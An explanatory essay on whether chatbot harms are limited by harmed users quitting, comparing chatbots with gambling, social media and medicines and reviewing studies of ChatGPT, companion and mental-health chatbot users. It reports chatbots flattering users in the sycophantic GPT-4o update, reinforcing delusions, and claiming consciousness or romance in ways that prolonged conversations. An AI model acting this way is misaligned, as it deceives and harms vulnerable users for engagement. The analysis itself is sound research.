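# Why chatbot harms may not be limited by users quitting

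## What does it take for quitting to limit a product's harm?

When users quit a product that hurts them, the damage stops growing and the maker gets a warning. This protection may be weak for chatbots, whether they are general assistants like OpenAI's ChatGPT or offer company or romance, like Replika and many of the characters on Character.AI. The people a chatbot harms may keep using it, or use it more. There is evidence for and against this hypothesis.

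Two accounts that Kaj Sotala quoted in *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* (2023) show the contrast. One person, lonely in a new city, had spent about three weeks talking to ChatGPT late into the night, and then deleted it: "I could tell something is off." Another began as a sceptic, fell in love with an AI character, and found it very easy to open the chat window again after each conversation: "And suddenly you're addicted." If the chatbot was harming both of them, quitting protected only the first. (It is not certain that it was harming either. The person who quit also called it a huge source of comfort.)

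Attrition is when users stop using a product, for any reason. Harm is self-limiting when it shrinks without outside intervention because the people harmed stop using the product. A chatbot could lose many users to boredom and still have no self-limiting harm, if the people it harms keep using it.

### Harmed users and vulnerable users

A harmed user is someone who is worse off than they would have been without the chatbot, whether or not they know it. Nobody observes how that person's life would have gone otherwise. Someone who is still lonely after six months with a companion app might have been lonelier without it, while someone who feels fine might have made friends in the evenings they spent on it. Conversation records do not show whether a user was harmed. According to *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a 2026 study of conversations donated by Character.AI and Replika users, such records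 do not reveal a person's psychological state, and signs of emotional over-reliance in them are not enough to call a relationship harmful.

A vulnerable user is someone at raised risk of harm, for example because they are isolated, distressed or prone to delusion. Vulnerable users and harmed users overlap, but they are not the same group. One man in Sotala's collection realised, when his Replika companion asked, that he had nobody to support him. He came to believe that the companion had kept his family together. By his own account, he was both vulnerable and better off. Conversely, a person with plenty of friends and a steady mood can lose money on a bad business plan that a chatbot praised.

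It may also be hard to tell in advance who is vulnerable. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), which followed users over time, found no strong evidence that certain types of people are prone to problematic use. High motivation to use AI and high emotional use were stronger warning signs. If this finding holds, vulnerability partly develops after people start using AI, and a provider could not identify its vulnerable users when they sign up.

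A finding that lonely people use chatbots more doesn't show that chatbots harm these vulnerable users, since it could be true even if chatbots helped every one of them.

### From a harmed user to a changed product

Quitting limits harm only if several things happen in order. A user harmed by the chatbot must notice being worse off, trace this to the chatbot, be able to leave without too much difficulty, and then leave. The provider (the company that runs the chatbot) must then see the loss and change the product. A restaurant whose food makes diners ill the same night comes close to meeting all these conditions.

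The user's part alone has four steps, and the share of harmed users who get through shrinks at each one. If 80% of the people who reach each step get past it, about 41% of harmed users (0.8⁴) quit because of the harm. The 80% is invented, but the example shows that most harmed users can stay even when no single step fails badly.

Talking with a chatbot can make its harm harder to notice, because a false belief picked up from it doesn't seem false to the person who holds it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, suggests that users can adopt incorrect beliefs from the assistant without being aware of it. The study infers this indirectly, from transcripts and users' ratings. If this happens, the user has no reason to leave and may well trust the chatbot more than before.

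Others notice that something is wrong but don't blame the chatbot. Someone who started using a chatbot because they were lonely, and who now sleeps badly and sees friends less, can easily blame the loneliness and would naturally respond by using the chatbot more. Vulnerable users are especially likely to make this mistake because their troubles began before they used the product.

How hard it is to leave a chatbot depends on how attached the user is. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it, mostly for work. Few talked of moving to another company's chatbot, because for many the companion existed only in that model.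 "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. The posts came from just 381 accounts, presumably among the most attached users, and Lai did not examine whether GPT-4o had harmed them. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), less attached users of AI companions described switching platforms as a possible response to harm, especially if they could take their conversation history with them.

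Being able to quit easily limits harm only if users do quit. The second of Sotala's two users could have quit for good at any time, but described missing the chatbot whenever they returned to ordinary life.

Providers track retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, but people leave and return for many reasons. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), which describes a system for choosing which chatbot changes are worth testing in a live experiment, uses a measure of whether a user returns within six hours. The paper warns that this measure cannot distinguish users who returned because the assistant was useful from those who returned because it was not. A provider's usage log (its record of conversations, including who had them, when and for how long) can show that someone came back at three in the morning, but not what they gave up to do so.

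A provider can also notice that users are leaving and draw the wrong lesson. Chatbots sometimes refuse risky requests, and a refusal can annoy people into quitting. *RAW* (2026) treats refusals as a cause of attrition and proposes a way for companies to measure the effect from their own logs. They would find near-identical requests that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes fulfilled, then compare how often the users carried on. A company that acted on that comparison alone would loosen its safeguards, so attrition would have changed the product, possibly for the worse.

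### Ending exposure and informing the provider

Quitting ends one person's exposure to the product, and the provider may learn something from it. If the provider learns nothing, quitting limits the harm but does not end it.

Suppose 1,000 people a month start using a chatbot in a way that harms them, and half of those still using it quit each month. The number exposed settles at 2,000, where the 1,000 who leave each month match the 1,000 who arrive. If only 5% quit each month, it settles at 20,000. The number equals monthly arrivals divided by the monthly quitting rate. It falls when people quit faster, but it reaches zero only if people stop arriving or the provider changes the product. Speed also matters for each individual, because someone who acts on dangerous advice after one conversation gains little from deleting the app the next day.

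*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, supplied the usual terms for how customers put pressure on an organisation. Exit is leaving, and voice is complaining. Complaints have force because customers might leave, but customers who have already left rarely go on complaining.

Quitting on its own can be a weak signal that something needs to change. Smith and Hill (2026), in *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, studied 316 communities on the discussion site Reddit that had been through a conflict involving their volunteer moderators. They measured voice, or complaint, as negative mentions of moderators per day, and exit as the share of active members who stopped posting for at least three weeks. They then checked whether the community's rules or moderators changed in the same period. The predicted chance of change was 38% at a high level of complaint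 (1.23 mentions a day), compared with 22% at a low level (0.10). It was 33% when 2.2% of active members left, compared with 32% when none did.

Smith and Hill suggest that moderators can learn what is wrong from a complaint, but a member might leave for any reason, such as the end of the football season. Their results are correlations, and their measure counts members who are on holiday or banned as having left. Reddit's moderators also lose no money when a member leaves. A company loses money when subscribers leave, so it has more reason to care, but it also has to work out why they left.

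As with quitting, a user has to notice a harm and trace it to the chatbot before complaining about it. Complaints therefore help mainly where people understand the problem and cannot easily leave. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, modelled complaint as part of a continuing relationship between firm and customer, tested the model on tweets to US airlines, and concluded that customers are more likely to complain in concentrated markets, where they have fewer alternatives. A user who believes that a companion lives in one company's model sees no alternative to that company. The #Keep4o protesters did complain, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. But they were asking for the product's return, so if GPT-4o was harming some of them, their complaints prolonged the harm. Companies can be less receptive to complaints about harm itself. A few of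 the people interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* had tried to report harmful experiences to companion platforms and were deflected, blamed or ignored.

### How users' behaviour reaches the chatbot

A provider can change a chatbot by editing its standing instructions, but the deeper changes come from training. A model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's next two steps. Engineers fine-tune the model on good answers written by people or existing models, and then they use reinforcement learning. In this step, the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely.

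Users can enter at several points. Explicit feedback is a rating that a user chooses to give, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, and a company can turn it into a reward signal. Preference data are records of which replies people favoured. From these a company can train a preference model, a separate model that scores replies and whose scores then guide the chatbot's training. In the standard method, replies A and B get scores r(A) and r(B), and training fits the scores to people's choices using the formula

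P(people favour A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When the scores are equal, people pick A half the time, and when A leads by one point, they pick it about 73% of the time. The formula has no term for whether A helped anyone. The scores also reflect only the people who supplied the choices, so they leave out anyone who had already quit.

Developers can also use chat logs to improve a model. *WildFeedback* (2024) labels users' follow-up messages as signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as a complaint that the model ignored a request or gave too little detail, and uses them to align a model. But a user who has quit sends no follow-up message to label. Logs also help OpenAI decide which model to release. It tries a candidate on a small number of users and compares ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

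User feedback is only one part of what shapes a chatbot in training. OpenAI also rewards its models for correctness, safety and agreement with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how they should behave. Laboratories also train on synthetic data, which is text produced by models, such as the answers used in the fine-tuning step. These other influences can weaken the effect that a skew in who stays and who gives ratings has on the finished chatbot.

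A company can still release a sycophantic model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the model before release had liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

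### Sotala's case for optimism

Sotala, who worked for a company that develops coaching chatbots, thought in 2023 that harm from chatbot relationships would largely correct itself. A chatbot that eases loneliness might make a person braver about dating, since rejection would frighten them less. To Sotala, what users call addiction seemed more like infatuation, which fades much as a starving person eats all they can for a while and then gets full. Sotala also argued that if a need requires another human, a chatbot won't satisfy it and the person will keep looking.

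In the discussion of *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* on the forum LessWrong, Sotala extended this into a prediction about the market, arguing that people generally know what is good or bad for them and that a chatbot that will talk about anything will also talk about a user's worry about spending too much time with it. If the public found out that a company had built a manipulative chatbot, "people would flock to the more wholesome competitors", which would gain status as their users visibly did better. Some people would get hooked in the short run, perhaps as many as already get hooked on other things to the point of nearly ruining their lives, but "probably that proportion would shrink over time".

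Another commenter, Raemon, was far more pessimistic and asked what a company has a financial incentive to build. Facebook had faced a huge backlash for manipulating people, and people kept using it anyway. Raemon also expected chatbot users to already be in a worse psychological state than average, and pointed out that feeling bad about a habit can help keep a person in it.

Sotala replied that people stay on Facebook because their friends are there, whereas a chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends use a different one. Sotala thought computer games were a better comparison, because players who dislike one game can switch to another, and the games designed to maximise engagement are far from dominating the market. This is a good answer about friends as a reason to stay, but it does not cover the attachment to a particular character that the #Keep4o protesters described two years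 later, which had nothing to do with other users.

Sotala also reported becoming more pessimistic in 2025, but for a different reason, after reading about thousands of reviews that raved about the sycophantic GPT-4o. Such chatbots now seemed more comparable to communities that run on bad reasoning and whose members are happy in them. Facebook's unhappy users know they have a problem, but a "surprisingly large fraction of the populace" might sincerely think a flattering chatbot is good for them. In that case, the stigma attached to ordinary vices would do little to discourage use, and nobody would be looking for a more wholesome competitor.

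The blogger Sean Goedecke read the backlash against the April update in a similar way. In his view, the engineers complained because the model's flattery was heavy enough for them to notice, not because they objected to flattery itself. He added that only OpenAI knew how well everyone else was responding to the new personality.

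## Which technologies lose the users they harm?

Sotala and Raemon based their argument on comparisons between chatbots and computer games or Facebook. The evidence is firmer for other products, because researchers have counted who stops using them, or at least who keeps paying. People tend to stop using virtual-reality headsets, some medicines and early voice assistants that have made them ill or let them down, while people harmed by gambling and social media tend to continue.

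### Nausea and side effects

Virtual reality can cause something like seasickness. The wearer feels ill during the session, knows why, and can take the headset off. *Factors Associated With Virtual Reality Sickness in Head-Mounted Displays*, a meta-analysis, put the average dropout from sickness at 15.6% across 46 experiments. It left out studies that reported no dropout figure, so the true average is lower if some of those had no dropouts. Dropout rates vary widely. In an experiment at the University of Sydney, reported in *Consumption of a diet high in fat and sugar*, motion sickness stopped 47 of 120 students (39%) from finishing a navigation task in a virtual environment. *Effectiveness and User Experience of Immersive Virtual Reality in Cognitive Rehabilitation*, a review of treatments for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, found that an average of only 7.0% of patients dropped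 out during treatment for any reason.

These are percentages of everyone who took part, so they do not measure what share of the people who felt sick gave up. They also come from sessions that researchers or clinicians ran, so they do not measure how many people buy a headset, feel ill and never put it on again.

Similarly, some people who get side effects from a new drug stop taking it, so the long-term users are mostly those who tolerate it. Epidemiologists call this depletion of susceptibles. Suppose 1,000 patients start a drug and 200 of them get severe nausea. If 80% of those 200 and 10% of the others stop within a month, 760 patients remain, and 40 of them have nausea. A researcher who surveyed the remaining patients would put the rate of nausea at about 5% instead of 20%.

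People can disappear from the group of long-term users without quitting. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* points out that some are missing because they have already suffered the harm that the study was meant to count. If a drug killed a tenth of its users, its long-term users would also be people who tolerate it, even though the harm was not self-limiting.

The selection can also make a drug look more harmful. *Cohort and Case–Control Studies* describes research on whether thiazides, a class of blood-pressure drugs, cause tooth decay. The drugs seemed harmful when the researchers included people who were already taking them, but there was no significant difference when they counted only people starting them. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* warns that the size and direction of such biases are hard to predict. Epidemiologists therefore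 often follow patients from their first dose, an approach that Her, Rouette and colleagues (2024) review in *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology*.

### Unhelpful voice assistants

Before today's chatbots, phone voice assistants handled short spoken requests, such as setting an alarm or checking the weather. When an assistant failed, the user usually knew at once. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used Apple's records of a real assistant to study whether such failures drove people away.

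The researchers sampled about 14,000 US smartphone users from two weeks in August 2021 and picked one exchange per user at random. Human annotators judged whether the assistant's answer was helpful. People who get unhelpful answers may differ from other users to begin with, for example because they ask harder questions, so the researchers weighted the two groups to make them alike in device, type of request, time of day and earlier activity.

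After an unhelpful answer, users mostly delayed coming back, with little sign that they left for good. The gap in the probability of returning peaked at 3.2 percentage points about 24 hours later and was no longer statistically significant after about a week. These users were also active on fewer of the next three days, but over 14 days the effect was weaker and not always significant. The researchers suggest that a failure puts people off trying the same daily task, such as starting navigation to work, at the same hour, and that they then forget the failure.

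A second sample, of 5,000 users over six months, gives better evidence of quitting. The researchers scored requests by perplexity, which is higher when the wording is harder for a language model to predict. "What is the weather" scored 3.3, while a question about barometric pressure scored 27.1. In the first sample, annotators had judged about 20% of answers to high-perplexity requests unhelpful, compared with about 7% for the rest. New users' requests were at first 30% higher in perplexity than existing users' requests, and the difference shrank over the following months. The new users who dropped out had made requests with an average perplexity of 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed.

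Xiu and colleagues see two likely causes. Some people with unusual requests gave up on the assistant, and others learned to ask for less, or in simpler words. Either change would raise the assistant's success rate without making it any better.

They also calculated how missing users could distort a satisfaction survey. Suppose 60 of every 100 users are satisfied, and the other 40 are 30 percentage points less likely to return. Twelve dissatisfied users would then be missing when the company surveys its active users, so measured satisfaction would be 60 out of 88, or 68%. The 30-point gap is only an illustration. The largest gap they measured was 3.2 points, which would raise the survey result from 60% to just under 61%. The gap may be larger among people who had many bad answers, since a single bad answer is only a mild disappointment.

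The study measured unhelpfulness rather than harm. The annotators could not tell whether anyone ended up worse off, and the weighting could not adjust for differences between users that the logs did not record. The study still suggests that a single failure, even an immediate and obvious one, has only a small and temporary effect on whether people come back.

### Gambling

Gamblers feel a loss immediately and know where the money went, yet gambling companies don't soon lose their worst-hit customers. Noticing a harm and tracing it to the product is therefore not enough to make people quit.

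People with gambling problems bring in much of the gambling industry's revenue. In Connecticut, *2023 CT Problem Gambling Prevalence Survey* (Volberg, 2024) estimated that the 1.8% of adults with gambling problems supplied 21.5% of revenue from legal gambling. Their share was 12.4% for lotteries, 36.6% for physical casinos and 51.0% for sports betting. Together with the 4.9% of adults at risk of a gambling problem, they supplied nearly 71% of overall revenue, CT Mirror (2024) reported. In Massachusetts, researchers at UMass Amherst estimated that at-risk and problem gamblers, together 9.9% of the population, supplied 90% of casino revenue in 2021/22, up from 74% in 2013/14, although problem gambling had not become significantly more common.

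The figures for problem gamblers alone are more relevant here, because at-risk gamblers, like vulnerable chatbot users, may not have been harmed. Those figures come from a survey that only 12% of the people approached completed, and gamblers are bad at remembering what they spent. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) cites a test in which only 4.1% of an Australian betting site's customers could report how much they had won or lost over the past 30 days to within 10%.

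Forrest and McHale used company records covering 139,152 British online gambling accounts over a year. The 1% of customers who staked the most provided 37% of revenue and the top 5% provided 67%, while the bottom half provided about 0.5%. These figures measure money accurately but do not show who was harmed. Forrest and McHale note research suggesting that only 7–12% of people who gamble above proposed safe limits experience harm.

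Few heavy gamblers in one British bank's records had quit six months later. In *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes*, Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues identified 2,168 customers who had put more than 10% of their spending into gambling in one quarter of 2015. Six months later, only 4.6% of them were not gambling at all, and the true share may be even smaller because the records miss cash bets. About half had already been gambling heavily three years earlier. Because these records follow the same people over time, they are better evidence that harmed customers stay than the share of a casino's revenue that comes from problem gamblers. That share could be half even if every problem gambler quit after one ruinous month, as long as new ones kept arriving.

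Many of these heavy gamblers were probably harmed, though not all were. The bank's customers whose gambling made up 10 percentage points more of their spending were about twice as likely to miss a mortgage payment, after adjusting for age, gender and income. This is a correlation, and money trouble can also come before the gambling.

Some gamblers recover without quitting. In Massachusetts, about 20% of at-risk gamblers became problem gamblers after the casinos opened, but about twice as many went back to moderate gambling, according to New England Public Media (2021). Others close their accounts, often after losing a lot of money. *Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling* found that customers who closed their accounts citing addiction had spent, on average, about three times as much as the highest-spending group of customers who had used the site's self-exclusion tool.

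Gambling companies have little financial reason to act sooner. According to Forrest and McHale, even generous limits on stakes or losses would make the businesses they studied unviable at their current size if regulators enforced the limits effectively. Britain's regulator has had to introduce rules to discourage companies from rewarding their heaviest gamblers with VIP status.

### Social media

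Many social media users say they would like to use it less but keep using it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on social media, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers gave one group a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Using it was optional, but 89% did, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests that they couldn't simply stop on their own.

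A separate treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their usual use, for three weeks. They cut 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group, so some of their earlier use was habit. From the two treatments together, the researchers estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. Participants also consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps, and someone who expects to cut down soon has less reason to quit today.

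People can use something more than they would like without being worse off for having it. Allcott and colleagues make this point, and their evidence of harm is modest. Paying people to cut down raised their overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better, and had no significant effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, which probably made the tool more effective.

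Users can also stay on a platform because other people are on it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew they might receive a real offer based on their answers. TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave while everyone else stayed. But the average user would pay $24 to have all the participating students at their university, including themselves, leave together. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $6.

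By this measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off if nobody around them had the app. The shares depend on the question. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users, but 57% of Instagram users, said they would prefer a world without the platform. Among users who wished the platform gone, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out.

Quitting a technology does not end the harm that comes from other people's use of it. Among students who did not use TikTok, 83% would have paid something to have it switched off on their campus.

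These results support Sotala's view that people stay on Facebook because their friends are there, a reason that applies much less to chatbots. But the habits and self-control problems that Allcott and colleagues measured do not depend on friends, and could keep someone using a chatbot too.

### What separates the two groups

Four features help explain why some products lose the users they harm and others keep them: how quickly people feel the harm, how easily they can trace it to the product, whether more use relieves the distress, and what they give up by leaving. The entries in the table are judgements about how these features apply to each product and to three harms a chatbot might cause.

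| Product and harm | Felt quickly? | Easy to trace? | Does more use relieve it? | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality: nausea | Yes | Yes | No | Low |
| Medicine: early side effects | Yes | Often | No | Depends on the illness |
| Voice assistant: unhelpful answers | Yes | Yes | No | Low |
| Gambling: losses and debt | Losses yes, debt later | Yes | It can seem to | Giving up hope of winning the money back |
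| Social media: overuse | Often not | Partly | For a while, as a distraction | Missing out |
| Chatbot: code that fails | Usually | Yes | No | Low |
| Chatbot: dependence | No | Hard | For a while | High for attached users |
| Chatbot: reinforced delusion | Often not felt as harm | Very hard | It may | Losing a source of agreement |

Users are more likely to notice a harm and blame the product when the harm appears quickly and is easy to trace. Whether they then leave depends partly on whether the product seems to offer relief and how hard it is to quit. People can keep gambling even when the harm is quick and obvious, because someone in debt may see another bet as the way out. Many of the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment knew they would prefer that nobody had the app, but stayed because being the only one to leave was worse.

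Five products are too few to show which feature matters most. The type of evidence also differs between products, from people abandoning a laboratory session to customers' shares of revenue. The features are best used for deciding where to look for harmed users who stay.

### Where chatbots fall

Users may respond differently to different kinds of chatbot harm. If a chatbot writes a program that crashes, the user sees the error within minutes, knows where the code came from and can try a competitor. A wrong fact is similar once someone checks it. These harms are in the same category as nausea and unhelpful voice assistants. But a program with a security flaw can run normally for months, and a wrong fact that nobody checks may never cause a complaint. Even obvious failures may not drive users away, since the Apple study suggests that some people stop asking for whatever went wrong and keep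 using the product for other things.

Dependence on a chatbot looks more like gambling or overuse of social media. It builds up slowly, it is easy to blame on the loneliness that came before it, and another conversation brings some relief. Leaving can also mean losing a companion, as it did for the #Keep4o protesters. A delusion that a chatbot reinforces may be even harder to escape, because the user may experience the chatbot's agreement as support. The comparison with other products makes it plausible that people harmed in these ways keep using chatbots, but confirming it would take studies of chatbot users.

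The same chatbot could lose the programmers it frustrates and keep the people who have come to depend on it. Its maker would then get a fairly good warning about bad code from users quitting, but almost none about dependence.

If chatbots keep users they harm, they won't be unusual, since casinos did so long before smartphones. But chatbots differ in how the remaining users can change the product. Gambling and social media companies also learn from their customers by testing new designs on them, and social media algorithms choose which posts each person sees, but people write most of those posts. A chatbot writes its own replies, and its maker can change those replies by training it on customers' conversations and ratings.

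## Do vulnerable or harmed chatbot users leave or use more?

The evidence from studies of chatbot users is mixed. People who talk to ChatGPT the most tend to report more dependence on it and less contact with other people, so some harmed users may well be staying. But in some studies of mental-health chatbots, people who were most distressed at the start were more likely to drop out. None of these studies followed harmed users until they quit, so they only partly test whether quitting limits harm.

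*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey in which 24% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for mental health. It is less clear how long the most vulnerable of these users keep using chatbots, and whether they end up worse off as a result.

### ChatGPT's heaviest users

The largest of these studies was *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. It included a survey, an analysis of usage logs and a randomised trial.

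The November 2024 survey drew 4,076 responses. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who on at least one day had been among the 1,000 people sending the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation. The other 2,333 came from randomly selected users of the feature. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, though only a minority in either group felt this way. They also reported slightly more distress at changes in its voice or personality. The survey appeared as a pop-up that people could ignore, and anyone who had quit ChatGPT would not have seen it.

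The log analysis used software to check the voice conversations of about 6,000 power users for signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most users showed any given sign rarely or never, but a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations.

The researchers also tracked whether these signs became more or less common in each person's conversations over about three months. For most people the rate stayed flat or fell, but for a small group it rose. The researchers could not tell from the logs whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had caused the rise. This analysis included only people who had used the voice mode on at least 14 days, roughly half of the power users, so it left out anyone who had quit early. It also measured the emotional share of a person's conversations, not how much they talked, so someone who doubled their use but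 kept talking about the same things would have shown no change.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the full results of the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. They asked each person to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and paid $100 for completing the study. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Participants could talk for longer than five minutes, so they largely chose how much to use ChatGPT.

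The trial measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being separated from it) and problematic use (compulsive use that damages other parts of life). Only some of the results come from randomised comparisons.

| Comparison | Randomised? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging voice and text | Yes | People used the engaging voice for 6.16 minutes a day and text for 4.35 |
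| Either voice and text, at equal daily use | Partly: people chose their daily use | People using voice were less lonely and less dependent, and had less problematic use |
| Personal and open-ended topics, at equal daily use | Partly: people chose their daily use | People discussing personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent, and had less problematic use |
| More and less daily use | No | People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, and had more problematic use |
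| Start and end of the month | No | On average, people became less lonely but socialised less |

The finding about daily use is the most relevant to whether harmed users stay, but it is a correlation. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total use, the heaviest users had significant falls in socialising and significant rises in dependence and problematic use. But most participants used ChatGPT lightly, with an average of 5.32 minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged only 27.65 minutes, much less than someone who spends whole evenings with a companion chatbot.

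Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and sociable people were at the start, so the link between daily use and loneliness isn't just due to people who were already lonely using ChatGPT more. They could not adjust for everything that happened during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more, even if the chatbot did nothing to make the loneliness worse. Dependence and problematic use were first measured after a week of use, so adjusting for those first measurements would hide any harm during that week.

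Comparing people at equal daily use also weakens the randomisation, because the voices led people to talk for longer. Someone who typed to ChatGPT for ten minutes a day may have been keener on it to begin with than someone who spoke to it for ten minutes. The advantages of voice faded among people who used it more.

Among participants who were already highly dependent after the first week, those using the engaging voice ended the month less dependent than those using text. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial tended to finish it more dependent on ChatGPT. This is another correlation, and they may have been prone to getting attached to chatbots.

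The researchers asked people to come back every day and paid them for finishing, so the trial did not test whether harmed users leave. Even so, 61% of the people they recruited did not complete it. If some of them stopped because ChatGPT made them feel worse, the results for the remaining 981 would look too favourable.

### People who reported harm

Most participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial showed little sign of dependence or problematic use. Moore and colleagues instead studied 19 people who said, or whose families said, that conversations with chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers obtained 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. All 19 people showed signs of delusional thinking. Some believed they had made a breakthrough in physics, such as faster-than-light travel, and others believed the chatbot was conscious.

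The researchers had a language model label the messages for 28 features, including expressions of affection and suicidal thoughts. In a sample that people also labelled, the model's labels matched the majority human label 78% of the time.

After messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, once the researchers had adjusted for how far into the conversation the message came. It was more than 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot claimed or implied that it was conscious.

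This is also a correlation. Affection might encourage people to keep talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to declare their love. Long conversations don't necessarily mean long-term use either, since someone could exchange 500 messages in one night and never come back.

Some of these people came back many times, exchanging tens of thousands of messages in hundreds of conversations over a few months. Many repeatedly went through crises while talking to the chatbot, and one died by suicide while messaging it. Another participant suspected that the chatbot had lied but decided to stand by it, writing that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

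These cases show that serious harm does not always make people quit, or quit in time, but they cannot show how common this is. Moore and colleagues found many of the participants through a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and someone who had deleted the app after one disturbing evening would have had little reason to join the group. People who were still deluded were also unlikely to take part unless a relative came forward, because they saw nothing to report.

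### Dropping out of mental-health chatbots

The best evidence on users leaving comes from studies of chatbots that teach people to cope with stress, anxiety or low mood. Many of the users were vulnerable, though not necessarily harmed, and the researchers measured their distress at the start.

*Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* (Tong, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Hong Kong that randomly assigned 140 adults to a chatbot and 145 to a waiting list. The scripted chatbot offered ten short daily sessions on subjects such as anger and loneliness. Of the 285 participants, 51 had dropped out by the final follow-up. They had started the trial with higher average scores than those who stayed, both for depression (9.57 versus 7.03, out of 27) and for anxiety (11.22 versus 7.33, out of 21).

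More people dropped out of the chatbot group (27%) than the waiting list (9%), so being given the chatbot may have put people off. But the distress figures combine the two groups, and some of the distressed people who left had never used the chatbot. The researchers did not ask anyone why they left. Access to the chatbot had also ended a few days before the final follow-up, so by then participants could drop out only by not answering the questionnaire. Twelve of the 140 abandoned their first session and never started another, which is a clearer sign of people quitting the chatbot itself.

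Clare, a chatbot built on a language model, is closer to an ordinary consumer product. People found it through online advertisements and could call or text it at any time. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed people who signed up in 2023 and 2024. Of the 527 who answered the first survey, 86% had elevated loneliness, 69% elevated anxiety and 59% elevated depression.

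Of 348 people who actively used Clare, 53 (15%) remained in the study after four weeks and 21 (6%) after eight. People who were more distressed or lonely at the start tended to engage less later on. This pattern seems to have continued after the first month. The 53 people who remained at four weeks had started with an average distress score of 6.25 out of 12, compared with 5.05 for the 21 who remained at eight weeks. Even the 53 used Clare less over time, sending about ten messages each in the first week and fewer than three in the fourth.

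People counted as remaining only if they both used Clare and completed the questionnaires, so some of the missing people may have kept using it. The study is still the strongest evidence here that distressed people may leave a chatbot sooner than others. It also shows how their departure can make a product look more helpful than it is. Average distress fell over four weeks among the people who remained, but Schäfer and colleagues warn that this may reflect who stayed, or recovery that would have happened anyway.

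A small Italian study found the opposite pattern. Gabrielli, Rizzi and colleagues (2021), in *Engagement and Effectiveness of a Healthy-Coping Intervention via Chatbot for University Students*, offered 71 students eight sessions over four weeks with Atena, a scripted chatbot. Five of the ten students with minimal anxiety dropped out, compared with five of the 14 with severe anxiety. The researchers suggest that the most anxious students were more motivated to continue. But if two more of the severely anxious students had left, the dropout rate would have been 50% in both groups. The Hong Kong and Clare results deserve more weight, although reviews that Schäfer and colleagues cite also reach different conclusions about whether people in clinical or at-risk groups drop out more.

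Dropping out of a study is different from quitting a consumer chatbot. Studies ask people to fill in questionnaires, and a depressed person may stop doing that while still finding the chatbot useful. Payments and reminders can also keep people in a study who would otherwise have left. In the Hong Kong trial, participants in a later batch, who received daily email reminders, completed an average of 7.9 of the ten sessions, compared with 5.1 in the earlier batch, which received none.

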